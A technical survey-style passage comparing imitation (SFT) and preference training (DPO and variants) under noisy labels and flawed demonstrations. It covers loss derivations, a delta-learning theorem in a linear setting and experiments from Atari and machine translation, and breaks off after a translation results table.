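# Learning from preference gaps and learning by imitation when training data are noisy

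## How imitation and preference training use imperfect data

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Its developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage they call post-training. Much of post-training relies on example responses, and two common ways of learning from them are imitation and preference training. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each prompt comes with one target response, and training raises the probability of every token in it. In preference training, each prompt comes with two responses and a judgement of which is better. Training widens the difference between the scores the model gives the better (chosen) response and the worse (rejected) one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main example, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

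The examples used for imitation often contain errors. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, cite programming bugs that GitHub Copilot learned to imitate and flaws in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Developers also use responses from other language models, some weaker than the model being trained, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes such responses as often noisy and fairly low in quality. Comparisons also contain errors, since annotators disagree with one another and superficial cues such as length or confident wording can sway a judgement, as Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) note in *PLC-DPO*.

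Developers of openly published models still commonly use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 as recent examples, though he regards DPO as a way to build a solid model, not the best one.

### The imitation loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum. The SFT loss for one target response is that sum with the sign reversed:

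$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Imitation training gives every target token the same weight in its loss, whether the token is right or wrong. At each position, a training step raises the model's raw score for the target token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. It lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If the model has already learned a fact and the target gets it wrong, the wrong token has a low $p$, so its score gets close to the maximum increase.

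The loss over a whole dataset is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data. If 30% of the targets for a type of question give a particular wrong answer, a model that fits them perfectly gives that answer 30% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar case to argue against plain imitation: a model should learn about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

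The SFT loss also has no term for responses the developer does not want. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons between assistant replies. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher. They attribute this to SFT moving the model towards the general domain, here dialogue, which includes both good and bad replies.

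### The preference loss

DPO starts from a model of how people make comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is 2 higher wins about 88% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 5 higher wins more than 99%.

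The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to earn high reward without moving far from a frozen copy of its starting point. That copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and is normally the model that SFT produced. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

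where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model by solving this objective on paper. The best possible model takes the reference probabilities and reweights them by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

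Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward:

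$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability that the model in training gives to $y$ after the prompt, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the one that the reference model gives. The implicit reward is positive when the model has become more likely than the reference to write $y$, and negative when it has become less likely. Like the SFT loss, it breaks up into a sum over tokens. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

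$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap, and the loss falls as it widens.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model must move from the reference model to produce a given reward gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, a reward gap of 2 requires the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses to be 20 larger than under the reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts, it need only be 4 larger. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference, which increases the risk of over-optimisation, where the model trains so far on an imperfect signal that its real performance falls while its training score still rises.

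The gradient of the loss shows what a single training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{chosen up}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{rejected down}}\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the term for the chosen response raises its probability, exactly as an SFT step on that response would. The term for the rejected response is an SFT step in reverse. Both are scaled by a weight that shrinks as the reward gap grows. At the start the model equals the reference, so every gap is zero and every weight is 0.5. Once a pair has a gap of 2, its weight is about 0.12. A pair with a gap of −2, where the model's ranking contradicts the label, has a weight of about 0.88. Rafailov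 and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Losses of this form are called "contrastive", and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that a close relative of DPO is an instance of noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique for telling positive examples from negative ones.

Two later methods alter the formula. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model, score each response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token, and subtract a target margin $\gamma$ from the gap:

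$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, also needs no reference model, and adds to the SFT loss on the chosen response a term with weight $\lambda$ that compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds are $P/(1-P)$ and $P$ is the response's probability averaged (geometrically) over its tokens. With $O_w$ for the odds of the chosen response and $O_l$ for those of the rejected one, the loss is

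$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log O_w - \log O_l\big)$$

### Three kinds of noise

Suppose Mia buys 7 notebooks at 8 dollars each and pays with a 100-dollar note. How much change does she get? The notebooks cost 56 dollars, so the answer is 44 dollars. Two weak models respond to this question as follows.

- Response A: "7 × 8 = 54. 100 − 54 = 46."
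- Response B: "7 × 8 = 54. 100 + 54 = 154."

Both are wrong. A is better, because it subtracts the cost where B adds it.

Target noise is an error in a response that serves as a training target. Response A has two such errors, the 54 and the 46. Order noise is an error in the comparison. It would occur here if an annotator marked B as better than A. A shared error is a mistake that both responses contain, like the 54, or more generally one that both sources tend to make. The table shows how each objective acts on the pair, with each number and sign counted as one token.

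| Tokens | Imitation of A | DPO, A chosen | DPO, B chosen by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "54" after "7 × 8 =" | up | no change | no change |
| "−" after "54. 100" | up | up | down |
| "+" after "54. 100" | down slightly, as "−" rises | down | up |
| "46" after "100 − 54 =" | up | up | down |
| "154" after "100 + 54 =" | no direct effect | down | up |

The first row matters most. A and B have the same text before the sign, so the upward push on those tokens from the chosen response exactly cancels the downward push from the rejected one. DPO therefore leaves the probability of the false product unchanged, while imitation raises it, and raises it most in a model that had given the right product a high probability. Neither method corrects the mistake, and DPO could not do so from any number of pairs in which both responses make it.

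If B had worded its first step differently, the two 54s would follow different text, and DPO's effects on them would only partly cancel. Nothing cancels when only the chosen response makes the error. Suppose a third response reads "7 × 8 = 56. 100 + 56 = 156." An annotator might reasonably still prefer A, whose answer is off by 2, while the third response's is off by 112. DPO would then raise the probability of 54 after "7 × 8 =" and lower that of 56, which is worse than what imitation does to the same token. The last row of the table shows a milder case, in which DPO makes 100 + 54 = 154 less likely because it appears in the losing response, even though the sum is correct. A preference label applies to a whole response and doesn't identify which step was wrong.

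Demonstrations contain no comparisons, so order noise affects imitation only if somebody picks the targets by comparing responses, when a wrong comparison can lead to a worse target. In DPO, a wrong comparison trains the model to favour the worse response. DPO's weighting amplifies this error when the model already favours the better response. At a reward gap of 2, a correct label gets a weight of 0.12 and a reversed label gets 0.88, about seven times as much.

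The Bradley–Terry model gives the worse of two responses some chance of being preferred, and a larger chance when the two are close in quality. It doesn't account for an annotator who reverses clear cases as often as close ones. Some pairs also have no right order, because the responses are equally good or equally flawed. Cho and colleagues put these in a separate category, ties. Any preference label on a tie is arbitrary, but DPO trains on it as if it were real.

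This vocabulary has a precedent in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes pointwise noise (low-quality texts) from pairwise noise (pairs in the wrong order) and concludes that DPO is robust to pointwise noise but performs worse with pairwise noise. The paper's first test of pointwise noise put low-quality text only into the SFT data behind the reference model and left the preference pairs clean. This shows that DPO can recover from a poor starting point, a narrower result than robustness to errors in the pairs themselves. Ye and colleagues likewise separate unreliable demonstrations from unreliable comparisons. They add that errors by people and models on hard tasks tend to be systematic rather than random because they come from failures of reasoning or from social biases. One would expect such sources to produce shared errors.

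### The reward gap and the quality gap

Two different quantities are called the "gap" between the chosen and rejected responses. The first is the quality gap, or delta, which is the real difference in quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) defines it as $\mu(x, y_w) - \mu(x, y_l)$, where the utility function $\mu(x, y)$ can measure human preference or anything else one wants more of. This gap is a property of the two responses and does not change during training. It can be positive on average but negative for some pairs. For example, Geng and colleagues label a larger model's responses as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected without checking each pair, so in some pairs the rejected response is better.

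The reward gap is a property of the model. It is zero for every pair when training begins, however different the responses are, and DPO widens it in favor of whichever response is labeled as chosen. If the worse response is labeled as chosen by mistake, training produces a positive reward gap where the quality gap is negative, and the loss falls as it would with a correct label.

A wide reward gap also doesn't mean that the model is now more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training changes these to −58 and −50. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 10, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the reward gap is 1.2 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.26. The rejected response is still about 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one. Values of −63 and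 −55 would give the same gap and loss, even though the chosen response would be less likely than before training, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B through DPO training on HH-RLHF. Before the models began to overfit, training rarely corrected pairs that they ranked in the wrong order. The loss fell mostly because the gap between the two responses widened on pairs that were already in the right order. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the comparisons, and even weaker evidence that it has improved.

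### Four views of training on flawed responses

Researchers who have trained models on flawed responses disagree about what makes such data useful. Geng and colleagues argue that a quality gap between paired responses is enough. Under their delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve from pairs in which neither response is better than what the model would write itself, as long as one is better than the other in an informative way. This can happen even when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same chosen responses makes the model worse.

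Ye and colleagues consider imitation the safer choice when comparisons are unreliable. In their experiments, SFT on faulty demonstrations still helped somewhat, while DPO on faulty comparisons added little or no further improvement. Their findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues partly because the conditions differed, since a quality gap can guide training only if most labels correctly identify the better response.

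Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that how well DPO works depends largely on the quality of the chosen response and much less on that of the rejected one. They also argue that a wide gap in quality helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. If they are right, training on pairs of weak and even weaker responses should help little.

The remaining view is that preference training works on noisy data only if it corrects for wrong labels. Wu and colleagues reduce the influence of doubtful pairs, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) changes the loss to offset labels reversed at random. More recent proposals estimate which individual labels to trust. Cho and colleagues sort pairs into correct, reversed and tied, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a reliability weight for each comparison during training.

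## Why the difference between two flawed responses can point the right way

The most developed theory of learning from flawed pairs is the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues. In its formal version, it states that for a model $M$ there are natural preference pairs, in which the chosen response has the higher utility $\mu$, that meet two conditions:

1. Low absolute utility: the chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
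2. Extrapolated gain: preference training on the pair improves $M$ beyond the utility of the chosen response.

A student that perfectly imitates a weaker teacher becomes only as good as that teacher. Preference training instead gives the student a direction, from the rejected response toward the chosen one, and the student can keep moving that way after it surpasses the chosen response. Suppose one weak model checks its arithmetic in half of its answers and a weaker one in a quarter. A student that already checks in 70% of its answers has nothing to gain from copying either, but it could still learn from the difference between them that checking more often is better.

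The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so one successful dataset is enough to confirm it, even if others fail. Geng and colleagues found that some pairs with a positive quality gap made their student worse. Developers need to know which pairs will work, and according to the theory, that depends mostly on the errors the two responses share.

### What cancels between two responses

In the question about Mia's notebooks, DPO left the false product alone because both responses began with the same text. The same holds for any pair. Let $s_t(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of token $y_t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the two responses first differ at position $m$, all earlier terms drop out of the reward gap:

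$$\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l) = \beta\Big(\sum_{t \ge m} s_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge m} s_t(y_l)\Big)$$

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, derive the same cancellation for the gradient and point out its drawback. The subtraction removes shared correct content along with shared errors, so if the model gives a low probability to a correct token that both responses share, DPO does nothing directly to raise it.

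From position $m$ onwards the contexts differ, so identical tokens cancel only in part. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) analyse one DPO step for two responses that differ in a single word in the middle. In their simplified model, the tokens before that word keep their probabilities, the chosen word becomes more likely, and the identical tokens after it become slightly less likely in the chosen response. This last result assumes that the model already gave those tokens at least as high a probability after the chosen word as after the rejected one. They also trained GPT-2 small on sentences such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", paired with the same sentence containing "negative". The gradients of the identical words were similar across the two sentences, and almost the same for some words, while the gradients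 for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

The update that remains after partial cancellation can fall on tokens that don't matter. Fodeh and colleagues train models to extract structured records from text. The tokens that determine whether a record is right make up about 20% of the output in one of their datasets and 13% in another. Most of the rest is punctuation and field names, and much of DPO's update can go to these tokens once the two outputs have diverged.

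Exact cancellation also depends on the form of the loss. Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each response's score by its length, so a shared opening cancels fully only if the two responses are equally long. In their best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. For a pair with those lengths, about 9% of the upward push on each shared opening token remains. The two responses in such pairs often had little wording in common, so they probably shared only short openings. If shared errors cancel in such data, they must do so mostly on average, across many pairs where similar mistakes are worded differently.

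### When subtraction reduces noise

Suppose that imitating the chosen response would push the model by an amount $a$ in some unwanted direction, such as towards rounding too early in a calculation, and that imitating the rejected response would push it by $b$. Preference training subtracts one push from the other. If both responses always carry the same bias, subtraction removes it completely. The part that varies from prompt to prompt follows the usual rule for the variance of a difference:

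$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)$$

With equal variances $V$ and correlation $\rho$, the right-hand side is $2(1 - \rho)V$, which is smaller than $V$ only if $\rho$ exceeds one half. Subtraction cuts the variance to $0.4V$ at a correlation of 0.8 but raises it to $1.6V$ at 0.2. The required correlation is higher when the rejected response is noisier, and must exceed 0.71 if $b$ has twice the variance of $a$.

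Subtraction also removes some of the useful signal, since the two responses share some of their good qualities. If it halves the signal, the noise variance must fall below a quarter of its original value for the signal-to-noise ratio to improve. When the noise in each response has the same variance, this requires a correlation above 0.875 between the two responses' noise.

The same arithmetic appears in contrastive decoding, which generates text by exaggerating the difference between a strong and a weak model's token scores. *EpiCoDe* (2025) considers a strong model whose scores have error variance $\epsilon^2$ and a weak one with error variance $k^2\epsilon^2$. If the errors are independent, the combined scores have error variance $(1+\lambda)^2\epsilon^2 + \lambda^2k^2\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the contrast. For $\lambda = k = 1$, that is five times the strong model's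 error variance. If the two errors were identical, the combined error would equal the strong model's.

There is good evidence that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models on questions from the HELM benchmark collection. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Overall, errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. The latter finding favours taking both responses from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did. But the paper measured agreement on wrong answers, not the correlation $\rho$ between two training updates, so its figures don't show whether $\rho$ exceeds one half.

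### A theorem about a weak and a weaker teacher

Geng and colleagues prove that the argument works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with two labels. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. A model is a vector $\theta$ of the same length that assigns the label 1 if $\theta \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. An unknown vector $\theta^*$ determines the correct labels by the same rule. Because the inputs are spread equally in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$.

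The setup has a student $\theta_0$ and two teachers. The better teacher, $\theta_w$, supplies the chosen label for every input and the worse one, $\theta_l$, supplies the rejected label, even on inputs where the worse teacher happens to be right. Both teachers may be worse than the student. Training minimises a linear preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big), \qquad p_\theta(1 \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

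Imitating a label $y$ would move the student along $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x$. Subtracting the step for $y_l$ from the step for $y_w$ cancels the student's prediction and leaves $(y_w - y_l)\,x$. This is zero whenever the teachers agree, whether both are right or both are wrong, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree.

The average step has a simple form. The inputs that a teacher labels 1 fill half of the space, and by symmetry their average lies along the teacher's own vector. Write $u_w$, $u_l$, $u_0$ and $u^*$ for the vectors rescaled to length 1. Apart from a constant factor, the average step is then

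$$v = u_w - u_l$$

Let $\alpha_w$, $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the teachers and the student make with the truth. Then $v \cdot u^* = \alpha_w - \alpha_l$, which is positive because the chosen teacher is better. The difference between the two teachers therefore has a positive component in the direction of the truth, however bad both teachers are.

A lean in the right direction isn't enough for the student to improve, because $v$ also contains the teachers' errors. Split each unit vector into a part along the truth and an error perpendicular to it, so that $u_0 = \alpha_0 u^* + e_0$, and likewise for the teachers. For a student of length 1, the rate at which its cosine with the truth changes at the start of training is $v \cdot u^* - \alpha_0\,(u_0 \cdot v)$. Substituting the split vectors gives

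$$\kappa = (\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\; e_0 \cdot (e_w - e_l)$$

The theorem's main condition is $\kappa > 0$. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ is 0.35 for a student with 80% accuracy and 0.02 for one with 95%. The second term is positive when the errors in $v$ line up with errors the student already makes, in which case training amplifies them.

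If $\kappa$ is positive, a short enough move along $v$ improves the student. The proof bounds how fast the improvement can level off, and training stops after a distance proportional to $\kappa$. Over that distance the student gains at a rate of about $\kappa$, so the guaranteed gain in cosine is of order $\kappa^2$. Training uses random batches of pairs instead of the exact average, but if the batch size grows in proportion to $d$ and the learning rate is small enough, the random deviation cancels at most half of the gain with high probability.

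A corollary explains why $\kappa$ should usually be positive if the teachers have fixed accuracies but their errors point in random directions. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the second term of $\kappa$ becomes small while the first stays the same. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1,610 dimensions for this example, which is cautious, because if the random term is treated as normally distributed, $\kappa$ is already positive for 90% of teacher pairs at around 65 dimensions.

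### The same example in degrees

A model with accuracy $a$ makes an angle of $(1 - a) \times 180$ degrees with the truth, so the student is at 36 degrees, the chosen teacher at 54 and the rejected teacher at 72. Their cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. These numbers alone don't determine the outcome, which also depends on how the three models' errors relate to one another.

The theorem has no counterpart for imitation, but the student's path under imitation is easy to find in the same setting. The average imitation step combines a push along the chosen teacher's vector $u_w$ with a term that shortens the student's vector without turning it. With small steps, the student therefore turns from its own direction towards the teacher's and ends at the teacher's accuracy, 70%. How its accuracy changes along the way depends on the errors.

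Suppose first that all the errors lie in the same direction. The three models and the truth then lie in a single plane, with all three models on the same side of the truth.

- Imitation turns the student from 36 degrees towards 54, and its accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 70%.
- The difference $u_w - u_l$ points to 27 degrees on the other side of the truth. The student turns from 36 degrees to 0, where its accuracy is 100%, and then on towards 27 degrees, where it is 85%.

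The difference works so well here because the weaker teacher makes the same error as the stronger one, but to a larger degree. Subtracting the weaker teacher's response from the stronger one's therefore leaves a push against that error. Because the student shares the error, the second term of $\kappa$ raises $\kappa$ from 0.096 to 0.164.

Now suppose that the three errors are perpendicular to one another, as they nearly are for random teachers in high dimensions. Imitation first raises the student's accuracy to about 81.8%, then lowers it to 70%. A little of the teacher's vector adds signal toward the truth, while its error adds little at first because it is unrelated to the student's. Averaging several independent classifiers often improves accuracy for the same reason. Training on the difference raises accuracy to only about 80.2%, then lowers it to 57%. The difference has less than half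 the signal of the teacher's vector, since $0.588 - 0.309 = 0.279$, and it contains the errors of both teachers.

The table adds two intermediate cases, where every pair of models has the same correlation between their errors (the cosine of the angle between the error vectors). The second column gives the share of correct chosen labels among informative pairs, which are those on which the teachers disagree.

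| Correlation of errors | Informative pairs in the right order | Imitation: best | Imitation: end | Difference: best | Difference: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 81.8% | 70% | 80.2% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 80.0% | 70% | 80.7% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 80.0% | 70% | 83.8% | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 80.0% | 70% | 100% | 85% |

If training stops at the best moment, learning from the difference beats imitation once the correlation between the two responses' errors exceeds about 0.3. If training runs to the end, it beats imitation only when the correlation is above about 0.92, and leaves the student better than it started only above about 0.986.

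The second column relates this to order noise. The teachers' accuracies are 70% and 60% in every row, so the average quality gap is constant. With unrelated errors, the teachers disagree on 44% of inputs, and the weaker teacher is right on many of those. With fully shared errors, they disagree on only 10%, and the better teacher is right every time. Shared errors therefore leave fewer informative pairs, but those pairs have more reliable labels.

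The best stopping point varies widely. If distance is measured as the multiple of $v$ added to a student of length 1, the best distance with perpendicular errors is 0.08, and by 0.16 the student is back at 80%. With fully shared errors the best distance is 4.1, over fifty times as far. The theorem's stopping point for perpendicular errors, 0.015, is very cautious and guarantees a gain of only about 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. Calculating it also requires knowing the student's and teachers' errors, which a developer normally wouldn't. In practice, developers would have to find the stopping point by testing on questions with known answers.

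If the teachers are instead worse than chance, with accuracies of 40% and 30% and perpendicular errors, imitation harms the student from the first step. The difference between the teachers has the same strength and amount of error as before, so training on it still reaches 80.2%. Here Geng and colleagues are right that the difference between two teachers can help the student even when each teacher would mislead it.

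The opposite happens when the student shares errors with the chosen teacher but not with the rejected one, as might occur if the chosen responses came from a model closely related to the student and the rejected ones from an unrelated model. Subtracting the rejected teacher then doesn't remove the shared error. With the 80%, 70% and 60% models, preference training makes the student worse from the first step once the correlation between the student's and the chosen teacher's errors exceeds 0.25. Imitation does so only above 0.53. A shared error helps preference training only if the rejected response also contains it, and preferably more of it.

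### From the linear classifier to language models

The theorem doesn't prove that imitation fails, or even that it does worse than preference training. Under the corollary's assumption of random teachers, imitation reaches the higher peak whenever the teachers are well above chance, as in the example. Geng and colleagues' evidence that SFT on weak responses harmed their language models comes from experiments. That harm is consistent with the theorem if the models shared errors with their teachers or trained past the best point.

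The linear setting also leaves out pairs in which both responses are wrong but one is clearly better, which best illustrate the hypothesis. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers are identical, so such a pair has no effect on training. The responses about Mia's change were a pair of this kind, and such pairs may be the majority in practice. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) examined seven datasets that paired a larger model's responses with those of a smaller model from the same family. Exactly one response had the correct final answer in only 18% to 24% of pairs, and in most of the others both were wrong. When only one was correct, it came from the larger model in about 66% of reasoning pairs and 85% to 89% of pairs from search tasks. If a model learns anything from the remaining pairs, it does so from differences in reasoning or search behaviour that the theorem doesn't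 represent. The paper also found that in one family, ZeroSearch, pairs that preferred the 7B model's response to the 3B model's failed to improve a stronger student.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether the training signal comes from the correctness of the final answer. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from one model and trained an 8B model with DPO on each combination of correct and incorrect responses. The base model scored about 71.1% on mathematics, and every trained version scored between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. In the linear setting, however, swapping the teachers reverses $v$ and changes the sign of $\kappa$, so an update that would have helped does harm. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the answer.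 That would make the results consistent with the hypothesis, since $\mu$ can stand for any kind of quality, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the utility has to be fixed before judging which response is better. Alternatively, some of the gain may not depend on which response in the pair is preferred.

The theorem's loss is also simpler than DPO's. It has no reference model, and its steps don't shrink as the gap widens, so the student keeps moving along $v$ until training ends. DPO's shrinking steps may make the stopping point less critical, but the teachers' errors remain in the update.

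More data doesn't remove them either. In the linear setting $v$ stays the same however many inputs the teachers label, and the corollary gets rid of the problem only by assuming that the errors point in random directions. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine what happens when one fixed pair of language models writes all the responses. Take a feature of style that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points, and suppose it appears in a share $p_w$ of the chosen responses and $p_l$ of the rejected ones. If the two models write independently, the feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

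$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones use bullet points, picking the response with bullet points and breaking ties at random identifies the chosen response 75% of the time, at any dataset size. A model can therefore widen its reward gap on most pairs just by learning to use bullet points. In the linear picture, such a consistent difference makes the error part of $v$ longer, so the student can improve less before it has to stop.

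## Experiments in which preference training gains and imitation loses

The case against imitating flawed data rests on experiments. The oldest used simulated robots and video games, where good demonstrations are often hard to get but it is easy to see which of two attempts went better.

### Ranked attempts at video games

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from a ranked list of poor attempts. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward function that gives higher-ranked attempts more total reward, then trains a player by reinforcement learning to earn that reward. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 attempts by partly trained programs, ranked them by true score and hid the on-screen score from T-REX.

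T-REX beat the best of the 12 attempts in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, the attempts averaged 14.5 points and the best scored 32, while T-REX scored 221 and a program that imitated the same attempts scored 13. Imitation scored lower than the average attempt in all eight games. T-REX failed in Hero, a maze game in which it scored 0, imitation scored 2,167 and the best attempt scored 13,235. T-REX also lost to imitation in one test with a simulated four-legged robot.

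Brown and colleagues then tested the method with order noise. They collected six judgements from online workers on each pair of attempts and used the majority view as the label. Between 59% and 88% of these labels agreed with the true scores, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best attempt in five games. In Beam Rider, T-REX scored 3,457 with only 63% of the labels right, slightly more than with perfect rankings. In Enduro, with 59% right, its score fell from 587 to almost zero. On a simulated hopping robot, where they added errors by swapping neighbours in the ranking, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs wrong.

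In another experiment, attempts were ranked only by when the learning program had made them, on the assumption that later attempts are usually better. On one robot task, this worked as well as the true ranking. The robot travelled 51 units, compared with 47 using the true ranking and 12.5 in the best of the ranked attempts. A crude rule can therefore supply the ranking if it is right often enough.

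T-REX trains its player for 50 million frames after the reward function is fixed, so the player can discover moves that appear in none of the demonstrations. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the player still reached 32,346 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeating a trick that was absent from the demonstrations. Some of T-REX's advantage over imitation therefore comes from this practice, which DPO lacks because it learns from a fixed set of pairs.

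### Flawed reference translations

Machine translation is closer to language-model training. Translation models usually learn by imitating human reference translations, some of which are poor. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) used two automatic quality models to score the human reference translations in FLORES-200. For translations into English, a 13B translation model called ALMA outscored the human reference in 73% of cases by one quality model's scores and 60% by the other's. One reference left the abbreviation "CEP" unexplained, while ALMA and GPT-4 both wrote out "Provisional Electoral Council".

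For each sentence, Xu and colleagues collected the reference, ALMA's translation and GPT-4's. The highest-scoring of the three became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They then trained ALMA further with SFT on the chosen translations, with DPO on the pairs, and with their own method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

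$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The table gives average scores from one of the two quality models.

| Further training of ALMA | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 82.66 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 81.99 | 82.42 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 82.07 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 85.74 |

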